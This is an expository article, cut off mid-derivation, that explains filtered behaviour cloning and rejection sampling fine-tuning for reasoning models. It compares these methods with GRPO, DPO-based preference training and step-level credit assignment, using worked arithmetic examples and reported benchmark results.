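# Limitations of filtered behaviour cloning and later remedies for training reasoning models

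## How a model is trained on its own successful answers

Filtered behaviour cloning, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, improves a language model by training it on its own successful solutions. The model writes solutions to many problems, and a checker discards those whose final answers are wrong. Training on the remaining solutions makes the model more likely to write similar ones. From about 2022, researchers used the method to teach models to reason in writing before answering, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. It needs very little human-written reasoning, often just a handful of examples, and it runs on ordinary training code.

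### Imitation with a filter

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Somebody records an expert at work, as pairs of a situation and an action, and a program learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, accordingly use "behavioral cloning" for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes example responses and adjusts the model to make them more probable. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, SFT minimises

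−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here π is the policy, the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The sum is small when the model gives every token of the example a high probability. It doesn't depend on the example's quality, so a model trained on a sloppy expert's examples learns to reproduce the expert's mistakes.

In filtered behaviour cloning, the model generates its own demonstrations instead of copying an outside expert's, and a filter keeps the ones that worked. The method is also used outside language. For a baseline in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a robot-control model made 30 attempts at each task in simulation, and fine-tuning used only the episodes that the simulator flagged as successes. For a language model, an attempt is one sampled response, made up of a trace (the written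 reasoning) and a final answer.

Take a small arithmetic problem. Pens come in packs of 6; Mara buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pens; how many does she have left? Suppose the model makes four attempts:

1. 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 15. Answer: 15.
2. 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 14. Answer: 14.
3. 6 + 9 = 15. Answer: 15.
4. 4 + 6 = 10, and 10 − 9 = 1. Answer: 1.

The checker compares each final answer with the stored one, 15. Attempts 1 and 3 pass, although there is no good reason to add 6 and 9. Attempt 2 had the right plan but fails because of an error in the last subtraction. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of every token in the two passing attempts, just as it would for an expert's demonstrations.

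*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the ideal result of each round by treating the method as a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting data and fitting a model to it. The target is the old policy multiplied by the reward (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the old policy gave the four attempts above probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and no other attempts were possible, the target would be 0.8, 0, 0.2 and 0. The sound trace and the nonsensical one keep their old ratio of four to one because both reach the correct answer. Real fine-tuning only approximates this target, since it uses a few samples and a limited number of steps. It also changes parameters that the model uses for every other problem, which is intended, because the training is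 meant to improve the model on more than the problem about Mara's pens.

### The loop in STaR

The best-known early version for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built around a pretrained model M, a set of problems with known final answers, and a prompt containing a few worked examples (ten, say). Without the answer hints that the full method adds, it goes like this:

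1. Set M₀ = M.
2. In round n, show Mₙ₋₁ the worked examples followed by each problem in turn, and let it write one trace and one final answer.
3. Keep the attempts whose final answer matches the known one. Call this set Dₙ.
4. Fine-tune the original model M on Dₙ. The result is Mₙ.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

The model makes its one attempt at each problem by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. In the full method, the model also retries the problems it failed with the correct answer shown, a step called rationalisation.

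Step 4 discards the improved model and starts again from M, which Zelikman and colleagues say is "to avoid overfitting". A model that solves a problem in round 3 will mostly solve it again in round 4, with a similar trace. If training continued from one round to the next, the same weights would be trained on the easy problems repeatedly and could overfit to them. With a restart, the earlier rounds influence Mₙ only through the data they helped to produce.

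Singh and colleagues tested this choice on programming problems. Continuing from the previous model and restarting from the base model gave similar scores on APPS, the benchmark that supplied the training problems, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate a computer, still starts every supervised round from the same base checkpoint and keeps the successful examples from all earlier rounds in the training set.

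Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR without hints scored 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without written reasoning. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the scores were 10.1% and 5.8% respectively. STaR also used less data, because its final training set included only the problems the model had solved, which were 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 25.0% of those in GSM8K.

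These results are historically important because they showed that a model could improve its reasoning with traces that no human had written. They are weaker evidence of what filtering contributes, because the baseline neither writes traces nor selects them. The CommonsenseQA result also depended heavily on including worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out, accuracy was 60.9%, hardly better than the baseline. The loop also needs a model that already has some ability. It failed to get started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

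### The variants

Later methods keep the cycle of sampling, selecting and imitating, but change how many attempts the model makes, which weights the next round starts from, and where the data come from.

Expert iteration is older than STaR and helped to inspire it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. At positions from the network's own games, a tree search simulated thousands of continuations and picked a move, which the network learned to imitate. The search made these demonstrations better than the network's unaided play, without any filtering. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied the idea to a language model that writes proofs in Lean, a system that checks proofs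 mechanically. They kept the successful proof searches and started each round of fine-tuning from the same base model. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out theorems proved in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The term has since been used more loosely, and *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to sampling each question 96 times.

Reward-ranked fine-tuning, introduced in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), comes from work on human preferences. The researchers drew K responses to each prompt in a batch, scored them with a learned reward model, and fine-tuned the current model on the best one before moving on to the next batch. Because the method sets no minimum score, it keeps the best response even when all K are poor. When a checker marks responses right or wrong, researchers usually keep only the correct ones, and RAFT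 is then another name for rejection sampling fine-tuning.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied rejection sampling fine-tuning in a single, large round. They first fine-tuned a model on human solutions to GSM8K, sampled 100 attempts per question from it, and removed wrong answers and traces that repeated the same list of equations. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the human solutions plus the remaining traces. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% with traces pooled from several models. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA gained nothing. It solved the average training question 88.7 times out of 100, but more correct copies of one solution add little, and those successes contained only 2.78 distinct solutions, against 5.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

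Gulcehre and colleagues applied ReST (reinforced self-training) to machine translation, where a reward model scores each output on a continuous scale. They sampled a large batch of translations and fine-tuned on it several times, raising the score threshold each time. Each round continued from the previous policy and included the original human data. Singh and colleagues simplified the method for problems with a right answer and called the result ReST-EM. They dropped the rising threshold, which has no effect when the only scores are 0 and 1, and also removed the human data. They sampled 32 attempts per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten successes per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data.

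| Method | Attempts per problem | Starting model of each round | Who generates the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, greedy | Original pretrained model | Model from the previous round |
| Expert iteration (Hex) | 1 tree search per position | New network, from scratch | Tree search guided by the latest network |
| RAFT | K, best one kept | Current model | Current model |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 100 | Pretrained model, one round only | Supervised model, or several models |
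| ReST | Many, above a rising threshold | Previous policy | Latest policy, plus the original human data |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64, at most 10 kept | Base model | Model from the previous round |

The evidence on the number of attempts is mixed. Zelikman and colleagues sampled with more randomness to collect more solutions, but the model got worse because more of its correct answers came from bad reasoning. The later methods depend on random sampling and benefited from it. Stronger starting models may explain the difference, though nobody tested this directly.

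Repeating the loop helps up to a point. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Singh and colleagues got 41.9% with three rounds and 40.3% with one round that used three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, which has about a third as many training problems, the second round lowered the test score.

### Reinforcement learning and on-policy data

Since then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has become the main way of training models to reason. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls it the newest of three kinds of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, and lists STaR among its forerunners. As before, a model attempts problems and an automatic checker sets a reward for each attempt. But an RLVR algorithm can also use the failed attempts, by making them less probable. GRPO, the most widely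 used RLVR algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem.

RLVR also usually trains on fresher data than STaR does. On-policy data are attempts sampled from the current model rather than from an older version or another model. Under the strict definition, every weight update requires a new batch of attempts. STaR is far from on-policy because it collects a whole dataset before training. From the second round onwards, it also restarts training from the original model, using traces generated by the improved model from the previous round.

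Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with GRPO in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, giving both methods four attempts per problem and 1,024 problems per iteration. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 23.6% to 52.3% with RAFT and 56.3% with GRPO. They then corrected RAFT for stale data by weighting each token according to how far its probability had moved since sampling, and capping that weight. The corrected version, still trained on successes alone, reached 56.1%. On a smaller Llama model, the same correction closed about two thirds of the gap. In this experiment, then, stale data caused a good part of the gap that seemed to come from discarding failures.

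### Pass@k and entropy

Average accuracy can hide how training changes the range of problems a model can solve. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@10. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its expected pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If, after training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@10 falls to 50%. Anyone measuring only pass@1 would miss the decline. Training doesn't always have this effect. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved their larger PaLM 2 model at every k they measured, usually with the biggest gain at k = 1.

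Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With base-2 logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08 bits. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same thing each time, so further sampling produces little new. Xiong and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly under RAFT, which learned faster than GRPO at first before GRPO overtook it.

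### Where the method falls short

Filtering discards failed attempts even when they contain useful reasoning. Attempt 2 at the pens problem, for example, had the right plan but was not used for training. A problem that the model never solves yields no training examples, however many rounds are run. Training can also concentrate probability on the first solutions found, before the model has explored better or different ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems can make the model worse at other kinds of task. A checker that tests only final answers accepts faulty reasoning when the answer is right, so 6 + 9 = 15 enters the training set as a correct solution.

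## What the filter does to the training signal

With fresh samples and exact averages, training only on successes changes the model in the same way as only penalising failures. Discarding failures therefore loses nothing in this ideal case, even though they are evidence of what to avoid. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, and the two approaches then give different results.

### Failed attempts in the policy gradient

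Let p be the probability that the model solves a problem x, which is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses y. A correct response earns the reward R(y) = 1 and an incorrect one R(y) = 0. Reinforcement learning tries to raise p, so it needs the gradient ∇p, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises p fastest. Because ∇π equals π ∇log π,

∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x)

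The last sum is an average over responses drawn from the model itself, so n sampled attempts can estimate it:

∇p ≈ (1/n) [R(y₁) ∇log π(y₁ | x) + … + R(yₙ) ∇log π(yₙ | x)]

If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failed attempts contribute nothing to the policy gradient, and each success contributes ∇log π, the same step SFT takes to make an example more probable. Sampling attempts, dropping the failures and taking one fine-tuning step on the rest therefore amounts to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, with this reward. Zelikman and colleagues gave this derivation for STaR and noted that their method approximates it in two ways. STaR uses greedy decoding instead of random sampling, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy but may bias it, and it takes many gradient steps on each batch instead of one.

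The same algebra covers penalties. Every attempt either succeeds or fails, so the probability of failure is 1 − p, and its gradient is −∇p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, turn this into a general rule. If each correct attempt has weight b and each incorrect one has weight a, the average update is

b ∇p + a ∇(1 − p) = (b − a) ∇p

Weights of 1 and 0 reward successes only, and weights of 0 and −1 penalise failures only. Both give ∇p.

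Training on successes can make failures less likely because probabilities add up to one. The four attempts at the pens problem have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose training could adjust a separate score for each attempt, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient for each score is then π(R − p). Attempts 1 and 3 are correct, so p is 0.5, and the four gradients are +0.2, −0.1, +0.05 and −0.15. Attempts 2 and 4 therefore become less likely on average, even though the filter removes them from the training data.

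### One group of eight attempts

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gives attempt i in each group the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25. If the standard deviation is computed as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model trained with a variant of GRPO, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt then gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

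| Correct attempts in 8 | Filter: weight if correct | Filter: weight if incorrect | GRPO: weight if correct | GRPO: weight if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | none in the group | 0 | none in the group |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

For the group with two successes, b − a is 1 under the filter and 2.31 under GRPO. If these weights were fixed, both methods would update the model in the same direction on average, but GRPO's step would be 2.3 times as large. On a single problem, a higher learning rate for the filter would remove that difference.

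The methods differ more when all 8 attempts are correct. Every reward equals the mean, so GRPO's numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. GRPO therefore doesn't update the model, while the filter trains on all eight attempts. If the model always solves the problem, p can't rise any further, and the filter's updates average out to zero. Each batch still pushes the model towards the correct traces it happens to contain, which is one cause of the premature convergence covered in a later section.

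With no correct attempts, neither method learns anything. GRPO, often described as learning from failures, does so only when the same group contains a success. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 would make all eight attempts less likely, and Xiong and colleagues found that this does harm. Removing the all-wrong groups was the most helpful single change they made to REINFORCE. When they also removed the all-right groups, their Llama model averaged 28.5% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.2% for unmodified REINFORCE and 28.4% for GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation added little. Much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE in that experiment therefore came from its own filter, which drops whole problems.

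### Where the equality breaks down

**Few samples.** The identity holds on average, but a single batch may be far from that average. For example, a model might have only two possible responses, a single adjustable score, and a 0.1 probability of giving the correct response. Rewarding successes gives an update of 0.9 one time in ten and no update otherwise. Penalising failures gives an update of 0.1 nine times in ten. Both average 0.09, but the first is much noisier. With groups of eight samples, the filter would leave nothing to train on 43% of the time. When the model usually succeeds, the success-only update is the less noisy one. This example overstates the benefit of penalties, because the only alternative to the wrong response is the correct one. A language model has countless alternatives, most of them also wrong.

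Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, found the same noise in simulated control tasks. Their filter kept only actions that a learned critic rated above the current policy's choices. In a typical task the filter rejected more than half of the dataset, and in some cases 90%, so each batch held few useful examples. Sampling highly rated actions more often corrected this, and their agents learned well even when suboptimal examples outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. This remedy needs a large dataset that contains some good examples.

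Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the first fine-tuning step on the successes is the policy gradient divided by the success rate. After that step the model has changed, but the attempts still come from the old policy. Further imitation moves the model towards a fixed target, the old policy's distribution over its successful attempts, and stops there. Repeatedly penalising the same failures has no such stopping point, because the logarithm of a failed attempt's probability can fall without limit. Two methods can therefore produce very different policies even if their first steps agree.

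The correction for stale data that helped RAFT multiplies each token's update by r, the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. When Xiong and colleagues left out the cap on r, the model did worse than with no correction at all. They suspect that a few extreme values of r destabilised training.

GRPO clips the ratio r of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. For each token, it uses the smaller of rA and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the advantage and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% in a successful attempt or fallen by more than 20% in a failed one. Clipping therefore removes different tokens from the rewards and penalties at different times, so their averages no longer match.

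**Length normalisation.** The original GRPO objective divides each attempt's total by its number of tokens, so each token of a 100-token failure gets ten times the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token failure. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that this favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, incorrect responses first got shorter and then much longer, whereas training on successes alone kept correct and incorrect responses at similar lengths. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on varying the prompts in RLVR, most reinforcement learning libraries now divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives tokens in long and short attempts the same weight.

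**Equal weight per kept example.** Suppose that training averages over the successes for each problem, so that a problem solved once in eight attempts counts as much as one solved every time. With many attempts, the gradient becomes ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. Averaging over failures and penalising them gives ∇p/(1 − p). On a single problem the two still agree in direction. Across a set of problems they don't, because they emphasise different ones:

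| Update | Factor applied to ∇p | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, divided by the number of attempts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successes, averaged over the successes | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Failures penalised, averaged over the failures | 1/(1 − p) | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

The filter with averaging therefore favours hard problems that the model solves at least sometimes. With n attempts, its exact factor is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p, which never exceeds n. ReST-EM's cap on successes per problem has a similar effect, giving roughly equal weight to every mathematics problem that the model solves more than about a third of the time. GRPO favours both very easy and very hard problems, as Lambert also points out.

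Davis and Recht conclude that these methods have closely related objectives. If p is the model's probability of answering a problem correctly, plain REINFORCE maximises the average of p over the problems, the averaged filter approximately maximises the average of log p, and GRPO maximises the average of arcsin √p. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either transformation to plain p, since a sufficiently flexible model maximises all three averages by always answering correctly. The choice can still matter for a model with limited capacity and training time, because it changes which problems have the most influence early in training.

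### A lower bound on the success rate

Another way to see what repeated imitation does is to ask what it maximises. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start by rewriting the success rate as an average over attempts from the older policy π₀ that generated the data:

p = E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y)) R(y)]

Here E₀ is the average over π₀'s attempts, and the ratio corrects for the difference between the two policies. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Putting the ratio in place of u gives

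p ≥ E₀[R(y) log π(y)] + a constant

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average on the right is the ordinary SFT objective on the successful attempts, multiplied by a constant. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate. The bound is exact at the start, when the ratio is 1 everywhere, and becomes looser as the model moves away from π₀. When a response has become three times as probable, its ratio is 3, but the bound replaces this with 1 + log 3, or about 2.1. The difference in slope matters more for training. At this ratio, the slope is 1 for the true objective but only 1/3 for the bound, so the incentive to make a response more likely weakens as SFT raises its probability.

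Qin and Springenberg's remedy is importance-weighted SFT, or iw-SFT, which maximises the average over the kept attempts of

(q(y)/π₀(y)) log π(y)

where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. With q fixed at π₀ this is ordinary SFT. As q approaches the current model, the update approaches the true policy gradient. The weight for a long response is a product of many token ratios and can become enormous, so they clip or smooth it.

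They illustrate the difference with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always does. The data come from a policy that pulls each equally often, so the successes include twice as many right pulls as left pulls. SFT learns to pull right two thirds of the time and succeeds 5/6 of the time. With importance weights and no clipping, the model learns to pull right every time. It never sees a failed pull, but the importance weights reflect that the old policy pulled both levers equally often. Since more of the successes came from the right lever, the left one must fail more often. The drawback is that the policy collapses onto one action, which happens to be the best one here.

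In a more realistic test, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, iw-SFT scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. It scored 64.1% against 60.6% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 94.8% against 94.4% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three more correct answers. The weights also weren't the ones the theory calls for, because a different model had written the traces and its probabilities weren't available, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting model's probabilities for π₀. In simulated robot control, where they could estimate π₀ from the data, importance weighting clearly helped on one of three mixed-quality datasets (75.8 against 66.2) and made almost no difference on expert data. The derivation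 is sound, but these results are weak evidence that the looseness of the bound is what limits filtered training.

### Is GRPO just filtered fine-tuning?

Samineni and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO itself reduces to what they call filtered iterative SFT. They start from the usual setup, in which the state is just the text so far and every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Writing a response is then equivalent to choosing once among all possible responses and getting a single reward. Next, they remove GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model and assume that no probability ratio reaches the clipping limits. This leaves a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, with positive weights for successes and negative weights for failures.

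The algebra is correct, but the name is misleading because filtered behaviour cloning contains only the positive terms of that sum. The version that Samineni and colleagues compare with GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts, samples from the current model, and drops groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect. It gives successes and failures equal and opposite weights, so it is essentially a policy-gradient method with simpler advantages than GRPO's.

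Their experiments support the narrower claim that the exact advantages matter little. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with the simplified method and 92.1% with GRPO. Whether the failures matter depends on the task and the model:

| Qwen2.5 model and test | GRPO | Successes and failures, equal weights | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% | 53.6% |
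| 0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% |

If GRPO were equivalent to filtering in the usual sense, the last column would match the first. It nearly does on GSM8K, but on Countdown the successes-only method scores 18 points lower than GRPO with the larger model and 6 points higher with the smaller one. In Russo's more accurate description, filtering and REINFORCE take the same first step, and REINFORCE is the special case of filtering in which the model collects new attempts after every update.

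### Can imitating successes make a policy worse?

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves that a related method, used for agents with many possible goals, can reduce performance, and that repeating it can steadily reduce performance further. The method labels each recorded episode with a goal the agent reached, even if it was aiming for another, and then trains the agent to imitate the episode when given that goal.

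A small example shows how this fails. Button 1 leads to room A two times in three and to room B otherwise, and button 2 does the reverse. An agent presses button 1 90% of the time when its goal is A, and button 2 90% of the time when its goal is B. It reaches its goal 63% of the time. If both goals are equally common, the pooled data contain as many presses of button 1 as of button 2, and two thirds of the episodes that ended in A began with button 1. An agent that imitates those episodes presses button 1 only 67% of the time when asked for A, and its success rate drops to 56%. Another round of pooling and imitation produces the same policy.

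Eysenbach and colleagues trace the problem to this pooling. Each round averages the agent's behaviour over all its goals, then shifts the average towards actions that suit the given goal. The shift improves performance, but the averaging can reduce it by more. Larger networks and more data don't help. Their correction divides out the average policy, and it changed the median result by just 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. The median gain was 149% when they skewed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and 62% when they did the same with goals.

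STaR and its relatives avoid the pooling because the checker judges each attempt only on the problem given in the prompt. The risk would return if developers recycled failed attempts as solutions to other problems. Eysenbach and colleagues note that, for a single goal, exact updates with newly collected data lead to the optimal policy.

Russo strengthens this into a guarantee that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate in any round, though it may barely raise it. If one lever pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the old policy pulls both equally, imitating its successes leads to pulling the better lever 50.5% of the time. That closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. The relative gain at each decision is at least the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates, which is their variance under the old policy divided by the square of their mean. When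 the available choices succeed at nearly the same rate, filtering barely changes how often the policy picks each one.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating exact rounds indefinitely converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. In Qin and Springenberg's lever example, the share of correct pulls rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9 over three rounds. In Russo's example, where the levers are nearly equal, reaching 99% correct pulls takes 230 rounds.

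A given response to a mathematics problem is always right or always wrong, so one exact round would bring the success rate to 100% on every problem that the model can solve at all. The result of a general habit, such as checking each step, is less certain, because the habit helps on some problems and not on others. Real rounds are also far from exact. If the model finds a particular correct solution once in a hundred attempts, eight samples will miss it 92% of the time, and training on the other successes can make it rarer still.

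## Penalising failed answers

A failed attempt shows a mistake that the model actually makes, and comparing it with a successful attempt can show where the mistake lies. Attempts 1 and 2 at the pens problem are identical up to "24 − 9 =", where attempt 1 continues with 15 and attempt 2 with 14. Their probabilities were 0.4 and 0.2, so the model reaches this point 60% of the time and then subtracts correctly two times in three. Fine-tuning on attempt 1 makes all its tokens more likely, including the opening it shares with attempt 2. If the probability of the opening rose from 0.6 to 0.8 and that of subtracting correctly from 2/3 to 0.7, the probability of attempt 2 would rise from 0.2 to 0.24. The wrong answer 14 would become more common even though the model had improved overall. In the earlier calculation, failures automatically became less likely because each attempt had its own adjustable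 score, but real attempts share tokens and parameters.

Attempts 1 and 2 are the same up to the subtraction, so comparing them directly isolates that step. Researchers have used such comparisons to train both the solver and a second model that judges solutions.

### A verifier trained on successes and failures

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, still trained the solver on successes alone, but used the failures to train a verifier, a second language model that ranks candidate solutions. In each of three rounds they sampled 16 attempts per problem and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the human solutions plus all successes so far. They then paired correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, drawn from all rounds, and trained the verifier V to minimise

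−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r(y) = β log [V(y | x) / G(y | x)]

Here y⁺ is the correct attempt, y⁻ the incorrect one, G a model fine-tuned only on the human solutions, and β a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as V, compared with G, shifts probability from the incorrect attempt to the correct one. This loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At test time the solver generates 64 solutions, and the system returns the one with the highest probability under V.

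V-STaR, tested with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, beat success-only training and an earlier type of verifier by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. The comparison with success-only training favours V-STaR because it chose among 64 solutions, while the success-only models answered once. The earlier verifier also chose among 64. Collecting failures over three rounds produced a better verifier than collecting the same number in one round.

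However, the verifier was poor at writing solutions itself. Its accuracy at this began to fall after a small number of updates, while its accuracy at choosing among 64 solutions was still rising. Hosseini and colleagues also used a verifier to select the solver's training data, keeping the eight highest-ranked successes out of 64 attempts, but saw no substantial gain on a set of short programming tasks. In V-STaR, the failures therefore improve the choice between answers but not the solver itself. Users have to generate many solutions per question to benefit, although the gains levelled off at about 16.

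### Preference pairs for the solver

One reason why DPO can spoil a solver is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two attempts, so it can improve while both become less probable. If the log-probability of the correct attempt drops by 5 and that of the incorrect one by 25, the loss falls as much as if the correct one had risen by 20. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw the probability of correct attempts fall in this way when they trained a solver with DPO on GSM8K. They prevented it by adding an ordinary imitation term. For each pair, their loss is

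−log σ(m) − α log π(y⁺) / |y⁺|

m = β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

where π₀ is the model at the start of the round, |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the correct attempt, and α sets the strength of the imitation.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into two equally weighted parts, one that makes y⁺ more likely and one that makes y⁻ less likely. Differentiating −log σ(m) shows that the weight is β(1 − σ(m)). It starts at β/2 and shrinks towards zero as m grows, so a failure the model has already learned to avoid gets hardly any further penalty.

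Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and sampled 30 attempts at each GSM8K problem, from which they made ten pairs. They added the human solution to the successes so that every problem had at least one. They ran similar tests on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy after one round was as follows:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
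| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Successes only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO plus imitation | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Doubling the data for success-only training on GSM8K raised accuracy only to 66.9%, so a lack of examples didn't cause the shortfall there. Pang and colleagues also found that success-only training raised the probability of failed training attempts almost as much as that of successful ones, as one would expect when attempts share most of their tokens. The combined loss raised the probability of successful attempts and lowered that of failed ones. On MATH, though, the penalties added less than one point.

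With further rounds, the combined method reached 81.6% on GSM8K, 86.7% on ARC-Challenge and 20.8% on MATH. Success-only training was run for just one round, so these later scores don't measure how much the failures contributed. The model also produces fewer failures as it improves, so the ARC data shrank from about 20,000 pairs in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

### Finding the step that went wrong

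Comparing whole attempts can reward wrong steps and penalise correct ones. Suppose a pair consists of attempt 3, which reaches 15 by adding 6 and 9, and attempt 2, which has the right plan but slips at the end. DPO then makes the model more likely to add 6 and 9, and less likely to multiply 4 by 6. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that DPO on arbitrary pairs did no better than SFT, and attributed this to such misplaced credit.

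They estimated the value of each step instead. Let Q be the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given point. The advantage of a step is Q after the step minus Q before it. In attempt 2, Q starts at 0.5, rises to 2/3 after "4 × 6 = 24" and drops to 0 after "24 − 9 = 14". The two steps have advantages of +0.17 and −0.67, so only the second should be penalised. In practice, Setlur and colleagues sampled continuations from points along a failed attempt and looked for the first step after which the model mostly failed. They cut the attempt off there and used it as the rejected example, with a correct solution as the preferred one.

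They also proved that with suitably chosen pairs, this per-step DPO has the same optimum as maximising the average, over sampled attempts, of

exp(A₁/β) log π(step 1) + exp(A₂/β) log π(step 2) + …

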